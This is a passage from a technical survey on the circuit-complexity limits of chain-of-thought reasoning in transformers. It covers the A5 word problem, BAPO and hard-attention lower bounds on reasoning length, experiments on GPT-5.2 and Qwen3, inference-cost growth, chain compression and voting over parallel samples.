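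The BAPO model permits unlimited computation on either side of the cut, so the running product in A5 counts as a six-bit summary no matter how many steps it takes to work out. Schnabel and colleagues caution that a BAPO-easy task may still be too difficult for a language model.

If any of the tests flags a task, that is a reason to expect the task to need a chain of thought. The forecast is strongest for tasks outside TC0, where it also applies to future models if the conjecture holds. For sensitive tasks inside TC0, it applies to models trained with current methods. If only the BAPO test flags a task, the forecast is based mainly on how models behaved in early 2025.

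### How much accuracy can survive without a chain

None of these tests measures how accurate a model could remain without its chain of thought. He et al. do this with a task's ceiling, which they define as the best accuracy any shallow circuit can reach on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. "Shallow" here means a TC0 circuit with a fixed depth and a fixed polynomial limit on its size. These limits must be set before the input length is chosen, because at any single length a large enough circuit could store all the answers. A transformer that runs a constant number of times is a shallow circuit, so the ceiling applies to it.

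They distinguish three degrees of seriality:

- A task is inherently serial if no family of shallow circuits solves every input.
- It is average-case serial if the ceiling stays below 100% by some fixed margin as inputs grow.
- It is maximally serial if the ceiling is no better than guessing, apart from a negligible amount.

How much a task needs step-by-step computation depends on the inputs as well as the problem. If almost every A5 sequence contains at most three permutations that move anything, a shallow circuit can find those three and multiply them. Its best possible accuracy then approaches 100%, although the task is still inherently serial. For uniformly random A5 sequences, its best possible accuracy is 1/60, the same as guessing. For uniformly random sequences from S5, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, a shallow circuit can do better than guessing but still falls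 far short of 100%. It can count the odd permutations to learn whether the product is odd or even, which rules out half the candidates and doubles its chance of being right from 1/120 to 1/60.

Random A5 sequences are as hard as the worst ones because any sequence g₁, …, gₙ can be converted into a random one. If h₀, …, hₙ are random permutations from A5, replacing each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ gives a random sequence. Its product is h₀⁻¹(g₁⋯gₙ)hₙ, since every other h cancels against the inverse next to it. Multiplying by h₀ on the left and hₙ⁻¹ on the right then recovers the original product.

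If a circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random sequences, we could run it on many randomized versions of any sequence and combine the answers to get the correct product. That would put the A5 problem in TC0. The 1/60 ceiling on accuracy therefore depends on essentially the same conjecture as the worst-case result.

He and colleagues prove three theorems about chains of thought. According to the Necessity theorem, if someone replaces a finished chain with text that does not depend on it, such as filler or a copy of the question, the model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. A shallow circuit can produce the replacement, and the model then answers in one forward pass, so none of the original chain's serial work remains.

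The Depth theorem limits how well a shallow circuit can imitate the chain. The imitation error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to any set of chains, averaged over inputs. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. If a model gets 90% of random A5 sequences right, any shallow circuit that imitates its chains has an error of at least about 0.88.

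The Locality theorem applies once the chain is complete. The model then needs only one forward pass to answer, so a shallow circuit can compute the answer from the question and the chain at least as accurately as the model does. All the serial work must therefore already be in the chain. The theorems do not require the chain to accurately describe the model's reasoning, or even to be readable to a person.

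Each theorem gives an upper limit, and a model may fall far below it.

### Experiments that erase the chain

He et al. trained transformers with two, four or eight layers to compute products in several permutation groups. The models that learned to write out each running product solved every A5 sequence up to length 128. When the researchers replaced the written products with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, against 1.7% for guessing. Models trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer also depended on their written steps, reaching 71% to 80% with them and at most 1.9% without them.

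Other networks learned to answer A5 without a chain, using the correct running product as the training target at every position. Networks with two layers could track about 8 permutations, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. The line Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their own A5 networks would give only about 31 for eight layers. The two groups used slightly different accuracy thresholds, but that hardly explains such a large gap. The number of permutations a network of a given depth can track therefore seems to depend heavily on the training setup.

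The experiments also included two groups whose ceiling is 100%. One, Z60, is addition on a 60-hour clock. The other, A4 × Z5, combines the even permutations of four objects with a five-hour clock. Networks trained to use a chain did no better than guessing on these groups too when the chain was removed. Networks trained on A4 × Z5 without a chain reached only 25% accuracy at length 128. They had learned the part of the answer that can be found by counting and were guessing among the four remaining possibilities.

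Larger models behaved in much the same way. The researchers described the A5 problem in words, as an object turned through a series of named orientations, and gave it to open-weight Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt included the result of every rotation the model would need. With up to 2,048 reasoning tokens, the largest model got 62% right for four rotations, 29% for eight and 4% for sixteen. With filler instead of reasoning, no model scored above 3% at any length.

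Accuracy fell from 62% to about 1% on sequences of only four rotations, a length at which the theorems do not rule out a correct answer in one pass. The same model's accuracy fell from 60% to 1% on Z60 and from 65% to 3% on A4 × Z5. He and his colleagues had expected almost no drop on these two groups, and they report that they were wrong. The effect of erasing the chain evidently depends on how a model has learned to solve a task, as well as on what the task requires.

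This matters for the results on mathematics. He and colleagues replaced the chains of four open models with filler on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the models' scores fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. They did the same with the largest model, Qwen3-32B, on AIME, an American high-school contest, and its score fell by 82 points on the 2024 edition and 69 on the 2025 edition.

The ceilings of these benchmarks are unknown, so the losses do not show that the problems are serial. The models may have learned to rely on a chain for problems they could have learned to solve without one, as they did on Z60. A context full of filler is also unlike anything in ordinary training. The ceiling of a fixed benchmark is not even clearly defined, since a circuit that stored 500 answers would score 100% on MATH-500. Defining one would require a family of similar problems that grow in size.

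If accuracy stays high after the chain is erased, the model can solve those inputs without it. On MATH-500, this was true of 13% to 33% of the answers, and the largest model had the highest share.

Other experiments shortened or scrambled the chains. With only the first half of its chain on the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-32B got 33% of the problems right, and the correct answer already appeared in 38% of those halves. With three quarters of the chain, the figures were 60% and 68%. The model could rarely finish the remaining work in one pass. Shuffling whole sentences lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any benchmark, presumably because one of the sentences still stated the answer.

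### A stricter meaning of "serial"

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim about serial tasks. They argue that progress on many important problems in machine learning requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. They also prove a limit on diffusion models.

Their definition of "inherently serial" is stricter than the one used so far. They count a problem as parallel if polynomial-size circuits can solve it in polylogarithmic depth (at most some fixed power of log n). These problems form the class TC, and only problems outside it are inherently serial. For an input of a million symbols, log2 n is about 20 and its square is about 400, so a method that needed 400 rounds could still count as parallel.

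None of the five tasks in the table above is serial in this sense. The A5 problem can be solved in about log n rounds by combining permutations in pairs, and reachability can be solved in about as many by repeatedly doubling the length of known routes. The random A5 problem is therefore parallel under Liu and colleagues' definition, although He and colleagues call it "maximally serial". Forecasts about transformers with fixed depth need He and colleagues' looser definition of serial. The stricter definition matters for systems whose depth can grow slowly with the input.

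The tasks most likely to meet the stricter definition are the P-complete ones, which lie outside TC if TC and P differ. The standard example is the circuit value problem, where the input lists logic gates that each depend on earlier gates, and the task is to find the last gate's output. This is easy to do by evaluating the gates in order, but difficult to do in fewer steps.

Liu and colleagues extend the claim to several kinds of simulation and reasoning. One example is Rule 110, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that updates repeatedly. A table with eight entries determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 can simulate any computer program, and predicting a cell many updates ahead is P-complete. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 that billiard balls bouncing off walls and one another can also carry out any computation, so predicting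 their positions is serial in general.

Liu and colleagues prove a new theorem about sequential decisions, using an environment where an agent first chooses between a logic circuit and a simple chain of gates of known length. Its reward depends on how deep a gate it can find that outputs 1. A good agent's choice shows which option has the deeper such gate, so offering chains of many lengths at once gives an estimate of the depth of the circuit's deepest gate that outputs 1. Estimating that depth even to within a constant factor is P-complete. Hence, if TC and P differ, no parallel policy can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible reward.

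They also argue that answering mathematical questions is probably serial. One can draw a school word problem as a graph of arithmetic operations, each of which uses earlier results. Evaluating such graphs is P-complete in general.

### From "P-complete in general" to "serial in practice"

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments concern the worst case. A parallel algorithm might still solve most instances that occur in practice, or approximate the answer well enough. In their Sudoku example, a player can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, while each square of a hard one may depend on the one before. Two sets of puzzles could take the same total work but differ greatly in how much of it can be done at once.

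The hardness proofs for Rule 110 and billiard balls use starting positions that encode a program. Given the conjecture, random A5 sequences are provably as hard as the worst ones, but Liu and colleagues offer no comparable argument for a random row of cells or a random arrangement of balls, and they say that average cases could be easier. Approximation also changes the physical example a great deal, because an engineer usually wants the pressure of a gas, which does not require the position of every molecule.

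The decision theorem is stronger in that it also rules out approximate solutions, but it concerns environments built out of logic circuits. Liu and colleagues list some ways around it. A slow, serial training process might discover a policy that then runs quickly, and some applications can tolerate terrible results if they are rare enough.

They also cite experiments in which simulated robots learned to move. On the humanoid, the most complex of three tasks, doubling the depth of a four-layer network worked better than making it 16 times wider. That fits the hypothesis, but deeper networks may have other advantages, such as being easier to train on that task.

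The argument about mathematics is the weakest. Drawing a word problem as a graph shows that evaluating the graph is one way to solve it. Proving that word problems are hard would require showing that they can encode arbitrarily deep circuits, and a forecast would also depend on such problems coming up in practice. A school problem with eight operations has at most eight dependent steps. A model with dozens of layers might handle those in one pass, if it learned how during training. Adding up a bill with 50 items takes more operations but little depth, because the additions can be done in parallel.

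The useful quantities for a forecast are the length of the longest chain of dependent steps in the instances that occur in practice, and how quickly that length grows with problem size. P-completeness indicates that a general shortcut is unlikely, but it does not show that typical instances have long chains.

### Classifying a real task: tracing variables

Suppose a model reads n lines of code that run in order and must give the final value of one variable without writing out any steps. We first need to specify what each line can do, because small changes to the allowed operations move the task between complexity classes.

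| What each line does | Equivalent problem | Circuit depth | Information flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a number to a running total | Sum of n numbers | In TC0 | Hard |
| Swaps two of five variables | The five-cup shell game | Outside TC0 if TC0 ≠ NC1; about log n rounds | Easy |
| Sets a new variable equal to an earlier one | Following arrows, one from each point | Outside TC0 if TC0 ≠ L; about log n rounds | Hard |
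| Sets a new variable to the AND, OR or NOT of earlier ones | Circuit value | P-complete; outside TC if TC ≠ P | Hard |

The third kind of program, in which lines copy earlier variables, resembles one that Schnabel and colleagues tested. They wrote two chains of assignments, one starting from the value "a" and the other from "b", and asked which value the last variable held. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models did much worse at this than at finding a single negative review.

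Schnabel and colleagues describe the task as a special case of reachability, but this alone does not settle its difficulty, because a special case of a hard problem can be easy. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues prove in *Reasoning About Reasoning* (2026) that pointer chasing, in which each item gives the location of the next, is also BAPO-hard. They add that the number of reasoning tokens it needs depends on the length of the pointer chain, not of the whole input. In code, the BAPO can use the suffix to fetch the line that set x. But if that line reads x = y, the BAPO cannot then fetch the line that set y, because its choice of tokens cannot depend on what it finds in the prefix.

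The sensitivity test supports the same conclusion when the chains are long, because redirecting any line of the traced chain to the other chain flips the answer. The number of sensitive lines therefore grows with the chain's length.

The next step is to look at the programs the model will be given in practice. In a typical file of 1,000 lines, the value of the variable in question might depend on a chain of only three assignments. Three lookups are then enough however long the file is, so the task is not serial on average. If every line extends the same chain, there are 1,000 dependent steps, although a parallel method could combine them in about ten rounds.

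Whether a model can manage ten rounds depends on its depth and training. The input lengths measured on A5 do not transfer directly to code with hundreds of variables, so a forecaster has to measure the chain length at which one-pass answers become unreliable.

A good measurement would vary the chain's length while keeping the file's length constant. If accuracy falls as the chain grows, but not when unrelated lines replace part of it, the dependent steps are the likely cause. The test should also include programs that only add to a total, because those have a shallow solution. If a model fails equally on both kinds of program without its reasoning, as Qwen3 did on A5 and Z60, the failure is better evidence of how the model learned to work than of whether the task is serial.

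## How reasoning length and inference cost grow with problem size

A task's token complexity is the smallest number of chain-of-thought tokens needed to solve every instance of a given size. Transformers can simulate a Turing machine that runs for t steps using at most about t tokens, which gives an upper limit. The lower limit is much weaker. Chains of about log n tokens leave a transformer inside TC0, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, the A5 word problem needs chains that grow faster than log n. For 1,000 permutations, that leaves a range of roughly 10 to 1,000 tokens.

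Ordinary complexity theory does little to narrow the range. Tomlinson and colleagues note that a lower bound on running time implies one on chain length, because an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer. If a forward pass takes about n² steps, a task that takes t steps needs at least about t/n² tokens. Showing this way that a task needs even n tokens would require a proof that it takes n³ steps, and there are almost no unconditional proofs that a specific problem takes more than n. Conversely, a proof that a task needs n² tokens would also prove that Turing machines need n² steps for it, which Amiri and colleagues describe as extremely challenging even for NP-complete problems. Both groups therefore proved their bounds in simplified models of attention.

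### Distracting every attention head

Amiri and colleagues studied transformers with hard attention, in which each attention head takes its information from the one position with the highest score. They proved that, for several tasks, these transformers need a chain of thought whose length is at least proportional to the length of the input.

A head that sees only one position could in principle pick up information about the whole input, because the whole input influences where it attends. For example, a single head can tell whether all the bits are 1 by attending to a 0 if there is one, even though every bit matters to the answer. So the parity result isn't obvious just from the fact that every bit matters and each head sees only one position.

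The proof rules this out by fixing some of the input symbols until the heads no longer respond to the others:

1. Fix some symbols so that each vector the network computes from the input depends on at most c of the symbols that are still free. An earlier theorem by Michael Hahn shows that this is possible with most positions left free, and that c does not depend on the length of the input.
2. Take the first token of the chain. For each head, layer by layer, find the position that could reach the highest attention score under any setting of the free symbols, and fix the symbols (at most c) that produce that score. The head now attends to that position whatever the other symbols are.
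3. Once every head is stuck in this way, the token is always the same. Move on to the next token and repeat.

With H heads in each of L layers, fixing at most c × H × L × T well-chosen input symbols determines a chain of T tokens and its answer, whatever the other symbols are. If T grows more slowly than n, the fixed symbols eventually become a negligible part of the input, leaving the rest free. But flipping a single free bit changes the parity, so the same answer can't be correct for every setting of the free bits. A chain that computes parity must therefore grow at least in proportion to n.

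The theorem does not depend on any conjecture. It holds for vectors of any length and any position encodings, even with a different network for each input length, as long as the numbers of layers and heads stay fixed.

The theorem's constant, c, is useless for forecasting, however. With the most favourable values in the proof, a network that reads bits and has two heads per layer has c equal to 5 after one layer, 325 after two and about 10¹⁰⁰ after three. For two layers, the theorem guarantees only that the network needs at least one reasoning token for every 1,300 bits or so. For three layers, it guarantees nothing at any realistic length. Forecasters can take the rate of growth from the theorem, but they have to measure the number of tokens per item.

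The same argument covers every task where fixing a small part of the input doesn't determine the answer. For finite-state machines, it shows that a machine whose task lies in AC0 needs no chain, while any other machine, including the one for A5, needs a chain of linear length. Computing the middle digit of the product of two n-digit numbers also needs about n tokens. The school method takes n², but Amiri and colleagues used a fast multiplication algorithm based on the Fourier transform to construct a chain of about n log n tokens. For 1,000-digit numbers, this reduces the chain from a million steps to roughly ten thousand, ignoring constant factors.

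A chain of thought can find the median of n numbers by listing them from the smallest up to the middle one, and no chain that finds the median can be shorter by more than a constant factor. Graph reachability needs a chain about as long as the input written in bits, and breadth-first search, which explores the graph outward from the starting point, achieves this length.

### Two inputs that look the same

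Tomlinson and colleagues reached similar conclusions with the BAPO model, which lets only an a-bit summary and b fetched tokens pass from the early part of the input to the late part. In their extension to chains of thought, a BAPO with the same constant limits produces each reasoning token and can read the chain so far.

Their proof for majority is easiest to follow when the summary is a single bit. Take three possible beginnings for the input. All three contain the same large block of "masking" bits, half of them 0s and half 1s, and they differ only in three further bits, which are 111, 011 or 001. A one-bit summary has only two values, so at least two of the beginnings must share a summary. (This is the pigeonhole principle.)

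Suppose the prefixes 111 and 011 have the same summary, and both inputs end in 001. Without the masking bits, the first input has four 1s and two 0s, so it has a majority of 1s. The second has three of each, so it doesn't. To tell the inputs apart, the BAPO would have to fetch the bit that differs. The proof prevents this by placing masking bits wherever the attention scores are highest, so that the BAPO fetches only bits the two inputs have in common. The masking bits contain as many 0s as 1s, so they don't affect the majority.

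A chain makes this harder to arrange because each new token can change what the BAPO fetches next. The proof therefore reserves fresh masking bits for every step of the chain, and for every possible summary and ending. If the input has room for them all, both inputs produce the same token at every step and therefore the same final answer, which is wrong for one of them. To avoid this error, the chain must be long enough to use up the masking bits, so its length must grow in proportion to n.

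The constant is again small. The proof guarantees about n/(2^(2a+2) × b) tokens, or one token per 16 bits when a and b are both 1. With a six-bit summary, the size that A5 requires, the guarantee falls to one token per 16,384 bits.

Similar constructions give linear lower bounds for reachability and for triplet matching, the problem of deciding whether a list contains two numbers whose sum with the last number is a multiple of a given number.

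The original definition limits the length of a BAPO's summary but not how the BAPO computes it. A BAPO could therefore solve any yes-or-no problem, even one that no computer can solve, with n + 1 tokens. It would copy the input into its chain, so that one side of every cut contained a complete copy. To make upper bounds in this model meaningful, Tomlinson and colleagues required that a BAPO with the same limits be able to compute the summary.

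With that restriction, majority takes at most about n log n tokens, because the model writes each running count bit by bit. Real models have single tokens for fairly large numbers, so in practice the total is closer to n. Triplet matching takes about n tokens, and reachability takes at most about n² for a graph with n points.

In pointer chasing, by contrast, a chain of thought can follow k pointers through a list of n entries by writing down each location in turn, which takes only k tokens. If k is the square root of n, a list of 10,000 entries takes 100 tokens. Entries that are not on the path add no tokens, so input length would be the wrong measure of size for forecasting this task.

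| Task | Tokens under hard attention | Tokens in the BAPO model |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | n | No chain needed |
| Majority of n bits | At least n | n to n log n |
| Middle digit of an n-digit product | n to n log n | Unclassified |
| Median of n numbers | n | Not studied |
| Triplet matching in n numbers | Not studied | n |
| Reachability, n points and m arrows | m log n | m to n² |
| Pointer chasing, k steps | Not studied | At most k |

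All entries omit constant factors. The hard-attention entry for majority follows from the general theorem, because fixing a tenth of the input bits cannot determine the majority.

Neither model covers everything that real attention can do. Ordinary softmax attention can average over all the bits at once, which in principle is enough to compute majority without a chain. The networks that He and colleagues trained on running parities also needed no chain to compute parity. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether, in a more realistic model, training could find a chain of sublinear length for any of their tasks. A forecast that chains grow linearly therefore assumes that trained language models behave like the restricted models, and this assumption has to be tested by experiment.

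### Token counts in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Tomlinson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on majority, triplet matching and reachability. They used problem sizes of 5, 11, 25, 51, 75 and 101, with 500 instances at each size, half with the answer yes and half with the answer no. The majority instances were as close as possible, so a single bit decided each one. The reachability graphs had up to three arrows per point, which kept input length proportional to the number of points.

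With reasoning turned off in GPT-5.2, or set to the minimum of 128 tokens in Gemini, accuracy quickly fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect on all three tasks at every effort setting, and its token counts rose roughly linearly with problem size. Gemini used far more tokens, between 8,000 and 9,000 at size 101 for majority and triplet matching, but its accuracy on majority still fell to about 75%.

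Linear growth in token use would be weak evidence for the theory by itself, because a model might go through its input item by item even when the task doesn't require it. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5.2 three tasks that a BAPO can solve without a chain of thought. Token use levelled off when the model looked for the largest number in a list or compared two strings, and accuracy stayed close to perfect. Token use kept rising when it looked for the last even number in a list, but was much lower than on the hard tasks. This difference between hard and easy tasks supports the theory better than the linear growth does.

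In another experiment, the researchers limited the length of the chain by turning off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and telling it to reason in its visible answer, using exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On triplet matching and reachability, 50 or 100 words closed only part of the gap in accuracy, and performance fell as the problems grew. With 200 words, the model was nearly perfect even at size 101.

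So at that size the model needed between 100 and 200 words. If the number of words needed grows linearly with problem size, a 200-word limit should become too short before about size 200, and problems of size 1,000 should take between 1,000 and 2,000 words. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions on larger problems, though doing so would check the theory better than more measurements at small sizes.

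GPT-5.2 did badly on majority for a different reason. When prompted to count the bits one at a time, it sometimes did so correctly, but often it jumped straight to a total or refused to write out the count. Tomlinson and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained or instructed the model not to disclose its reasoning. With its internal reasoning on, the same model was almost always right. So even when a short chain of reasoning would solve a problem, a model may not write it out when asked.

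### Other models, and puzzles of growing size

Amiri and colleagues had earlier tested two older reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, on parity, multiplication and the median. The chains of thought that led to correct answers grew at least linearly with problem size. For multiplication, DeepSeek-R1 used the quadratic school method, so its chains grew faster than the task requires.

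Reasoning length can grow linearly with problem size when a model works through items one at a time. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, hid up to 20 short records in a long text and asked models from several families to count them. In 1,000-token texts, median accuracy without reasoning fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. With reasoning, the models listed the records one by one, and their accuracy stayed high over a much wider range of counts.

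Shan and colleagues also found that some attention heads spread their attention over all the records when the models answered without reasoning, while with reasoning, heads in the same models attended to the next record each time the model was about to list one. In Qwen3-8B, the researchers could read the running count from the model's internal vectors 98% of the time when it was listing records, but only 46% when it was not. A reasoning chain that lists records one by one should grow with the number of records, and much less with the length of the text around them.

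On puzzles, reasoning length can grow with problem size up to a point and then shrink. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (2025) found that reasoning tokens grew roughly linearly for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, counting only the puzzles they solved. But o3-mini's token use peaked at a problem size of about 100 and then declined. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported the same rise and fall for DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on most of its puzzles. Past a difficulty that differed between models, they failed and used fewer tokens, although they were well below their token limits. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found the same pattern on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs.

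These declines are consistent with the lower bounds, which apply to the number of tokens needed for a correct answer. A model that writes fewer tokens than that should fail, and these models did. Because of these declines, a forecaster who extrapolates from small problems may overestimate how many tokens a model will write on large ones. Fitting the trend only to solved puzzles can also make it too shallow, because the large puzzles that a model solves are probably the easier ones of their size.

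Here too, the growth rate depends on how problem size is measured. The shortest solution to the Towers of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves with 10 disks and more than a million with 20. The length of a reasoning chain that lists every move grows linearly with the number of moves but exponentially with the number of disks.

Later models can also fail because they run out of tokens. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models on finding sequences in long lists, and found that they failed mainly because they hit the token limit. Raising the limit improved GPT 5.4's results, but more tokens did not always help. Some open models found the right place in the list, became uncertain and then repeated the same line until they ran out of tokens.

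### From length to cost

The computation needed to generate a reasoning chain grows faster than the chain's length. For each new token, the model uses all its weights once, which takes about two arithmetic operations per weight however long the text is. It also compares the new token with every earlier one in every layer and averages over the results. If the model stores what it computed for earlier tokens, as language models normally do, this second step takes about 4 × L × w operations per earlier token, where L is the number of layers and w is the length of the vectors.

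The number of earlier tokens goes up by one with every token the model writes, so over a chain of T tokens it adds up to about T²/2. Leaving out the prompt, the whole chain costs about

aT + bT²

operations, where a is twice the number of weights and b is 2 × L × w.

For a model with 8 billion weights, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a is 16 billion and b is about 262,000, so the two terms are equal at about 61,000 tokens. The cost is roughly proportional to length for shorter chains and to the square of length for much longer ones.

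The table below applies this to a task that needs a reasoning chain that grows linearly with problem size, at two rates. The lower rate, 10 tokens per item, assumes a fairly concise model. The higher rate, 85 tokens per item, is about what Gemini 2.5 Pro used at size 101. Compute is shown relative to the case that uses the least, about 16 trillion operations.

| Items | Tokens (10 per item) | Relative cost | Share from attention | Tokens (85 per item) | Relative cost | Share from attention |
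|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 2% | 8,500 | 10 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 11 | 14% | 85,000 | 200 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 260 | 62% | 850,000 | 12,500 | 93% |

When the problem grows from 100 items to 10,000, the number of tokens rises by a factor of 100. Inference cost rises by a factor of 260 at the lower rate of tokens per item and about 1,300 at the higher one. At 10,000 items, using 8.5 times as many tokens raises the cost by a factor of 48. At the lower rate, a prompt with one token per item would add less than a fifth to these costs.

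Amiri and colleagues accept that a reasoning chain of linear length does not change how computation grows with n, since reading n items already takes about n² operations. But they say the constant factor can be large. With ten reasoning tokens per item, the model processes 11 tokens for every token of input. This makes the first term 11 times as large as for an immediate answer, and the attention term 121 times as large.

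A chain that grows as n² needs far more computation, because the number of attention operations grows as n⁴. At 10,000 items, the chain would have 100 million tokens, and this model would need about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 600,000 times as many as for the concise linear chain.

Money and time have to be estimated separately from operations. Time is the simpler of the two, since the tokens have to be generated one after another. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, a chain of 100,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes and one of 850,000 takes nearly two and a half hours, even if the operations cost nothing.

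The attention term also depends on the whole chain staying in context. A model could instead periodically summarize its work and discard the rest. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives constructions for both cases. For a program that runs for t steps with s cells of memory, a plain chain needs a context of 4 + 6t tokens, while a chain with regular summaries needs 8(s + 3). With 100,000 steps and 1,000 cells, the plain chain needs about 600,000 tokens and the summarized chain needs about 8,000.

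Under such a scheme, the compute per token stops growing once the context is full, so the total becomes proportional to T. The model still has to write out the steps, and the scheme saves a lot of compute only when the number of steps far exceeds the amount of memory the program needs. It saves less when counting a list, because the whole list has to stay in the context and the chain is only a few times longer than the list.

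### What compression can and cannot save

Long chains are expensive, so developers try to shorten them, for example by training models on abridged reasoning or by penalizing length. Tomlinson and colleagues note that most of this work uses benchmarks with no natural measure of problem size, and so reports a percentage saved. That percentage does not show whether the saving will hold on larger problems.

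If a task needs a reasoning chain that grows linearly with problem size, any fixed token limit will eventually be too small, and raising the limit tenfold only extends it to problems about ten times as large. A percentage reduction in chain length can persist as problems grow, and it saves a larger share of the inference cost on long chains. Cutting a chain by 30% reduces the first term of the cost by 30% and the attention term, which is quadratic in chain length, by 51%.

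Amiri and colleagues tested how many steps transformers could leave out of their reasoning chains. They trained two-layer transformers to compute parity on strings of up to 500 bits, with chains that gave only every k-th running parity. The networks succeeded up to a k of about 3, regardless of string length, so they could skip roughly two in three steps. For the median, they always succeeded when they listed every number up to the middle, but sometimes failed when they listed only every second one.

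With a larger k, the network has to combine more items in each forward pass, and how many it can combine depends on its depth and training. The eight-layer networks of He and colleagues learned to multiply about 110 permutations in one pass, so a chain for A5 could in principle record only every 110th product. This would shorten the chain by a factor of about 110, but that factor is constant for a network of fixed depth, so the number of tokens would still grow in proportion to n.

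Training may prevent a model from getting near that limit. In *Chain Of Thought Compression*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified transformer with one attention layer as it learned to skip steps. If each step combines two earlier values, skipping a layer of steps makes the next value depend jointly on four. They proved that the training signal for a joint dependence on r values shrinks as m^(−r), where m is the length of the context, and that the number of training examples needed grows roughly as m^(2(r−1)). For a context of 100 tokens, that is on the order of 10,000 examples for two values and a trillion for four.

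The analysis uses a version of parity in which the network must also learn which bits count. This makes the task much harder to learn than ordinary parity, so the figures are probably too pessimistic for a model that can already identify the relevant bits.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose replacing written steps with latent tokens (vectors that the model feeds back to itself without turning them into words) and training these vectors to match the steps they replace. They report a 54.4-fold speedup with about the same accuracy as a full chain. This does not conflict with the BAPO bounds, because those bounds assume that each token carries little information, while one latent token stands for a whole layer of intermediate results. Larger problems have more results per layer, so a vector of fixed length should eventually be unable to hold them all.

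*Reasoning as Compression* (2026) argues that uniform length penalties and hard limits cut necessary steps along with padding because they treat every token the same. It proposes setting each token's penalty according to how much information the token adds, as estimated by a second model. That could remove more of the padding, but it cannot reduce the number of steps a task needs.

Token limits can also make models seem less capable than they are. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026), GPT-4o had 44% accuracy on an unfamiliar logical operation and 98% on a familiar one when answers were limited to 256 tokens. The unfamiliar operation led to longer answers, which the limit cut off. Without that limit, GPT-4o got all 50 test items right. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes a model that could count 40% fewer items with reasoning on than with it off, because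 it recounted in groups and ran out of tokens. A forecaster should check how many answers were cut short before attributing a failure at large sizes to the task.

Some reasoning chains are much longer than their task requires, and compressing them could save more than a constant factor. To find the value of one variable in a long program, a model needs a chain about as long as the path of assignments that leads to that value. If the model comments on every line instead, its chain grows with the whole file, and so does the saving from a better method.

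Tools affect the number of tokens a model writes more than compression does. The bounds cover only what the model computes by writing tokens, and the same short program can count a hundred items or a million. If the items are in a file, the model writes about the same number of tokens however many there are. But if they are in the prompt and the model has to copy them into the program, copying alone takes a number of tokens proportional to n.

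## What many samples or agents in parallel can replace

A long chain of thought takes a long time to write because the model generates its tokens one after another. A thousand copies of a model can write a thousand times as many tokens in the same time, so replacing a long chain with many short ones would save a lot of time if it worked. Copies that only vote on the answer can replace very little of a long chain. Copies can replace more of it if someone can check their answers, or if they pass each other intermediate results.

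### Voting over short chains

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, compared a single long chain of thought with a majority vote over many short ones on a graph problem. The input is a list of two-way connections between n points, three of which are marked s, t₁ and t₂. Exactly one of t₁ and t₂ is connected to s by a path, and the model has to say which. They proved that a single chain of polynomial length can solve every such problem by carrying out a breadth-first search. A majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length stays close to chance.

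The voting result assumes that TC0 does not contain L, which is slightly safer than assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. Each short chain amounts to a shallow circuit with random bits as extra input, and the vote adds one majority gate. If the vote were right slightly more than half the time on every graph, repeating it many times would make errors so rare that some fixed choice of random bits would work for all graphs of a given size. Building those bits into the circuit would give a shallow circuit for connectivity, which would contradict the assumption.

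The formal theorem guarantees only that, for infinitely many n, there is at least one graph on which the vote is right with probability below 1/2 + 1/n. It does not show that such graphs are common, and it covers only chains of constant length. Checking every possible chain in parallel, as in the earlier proof about chains of log n tokens, should extend the theorem to chains of that length, but not to chains of, say, √n tokens.

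Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, proved a similar result for transformers with hard attention, without relying on a conjecture. If each voter writes about log N tokens, a vote that always gets the parity of N bits right needs at least about 2^(N^c) voters, for some constant c above zero. But c is too small for this bound to be useful at realistic sizes. In the proof, c is 1/(4d), where d is the depth of a circuit that simulates one voter. With d = 10 and a million bits, N^c is only about 1.4, so the bound is about three voters.

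### The vertex query model

To study longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues used a simplified model in which an algorithm can learn about the graph only by naming a point and receiving a list of its neighbours. The number of these queries stands in for the length of the chain.

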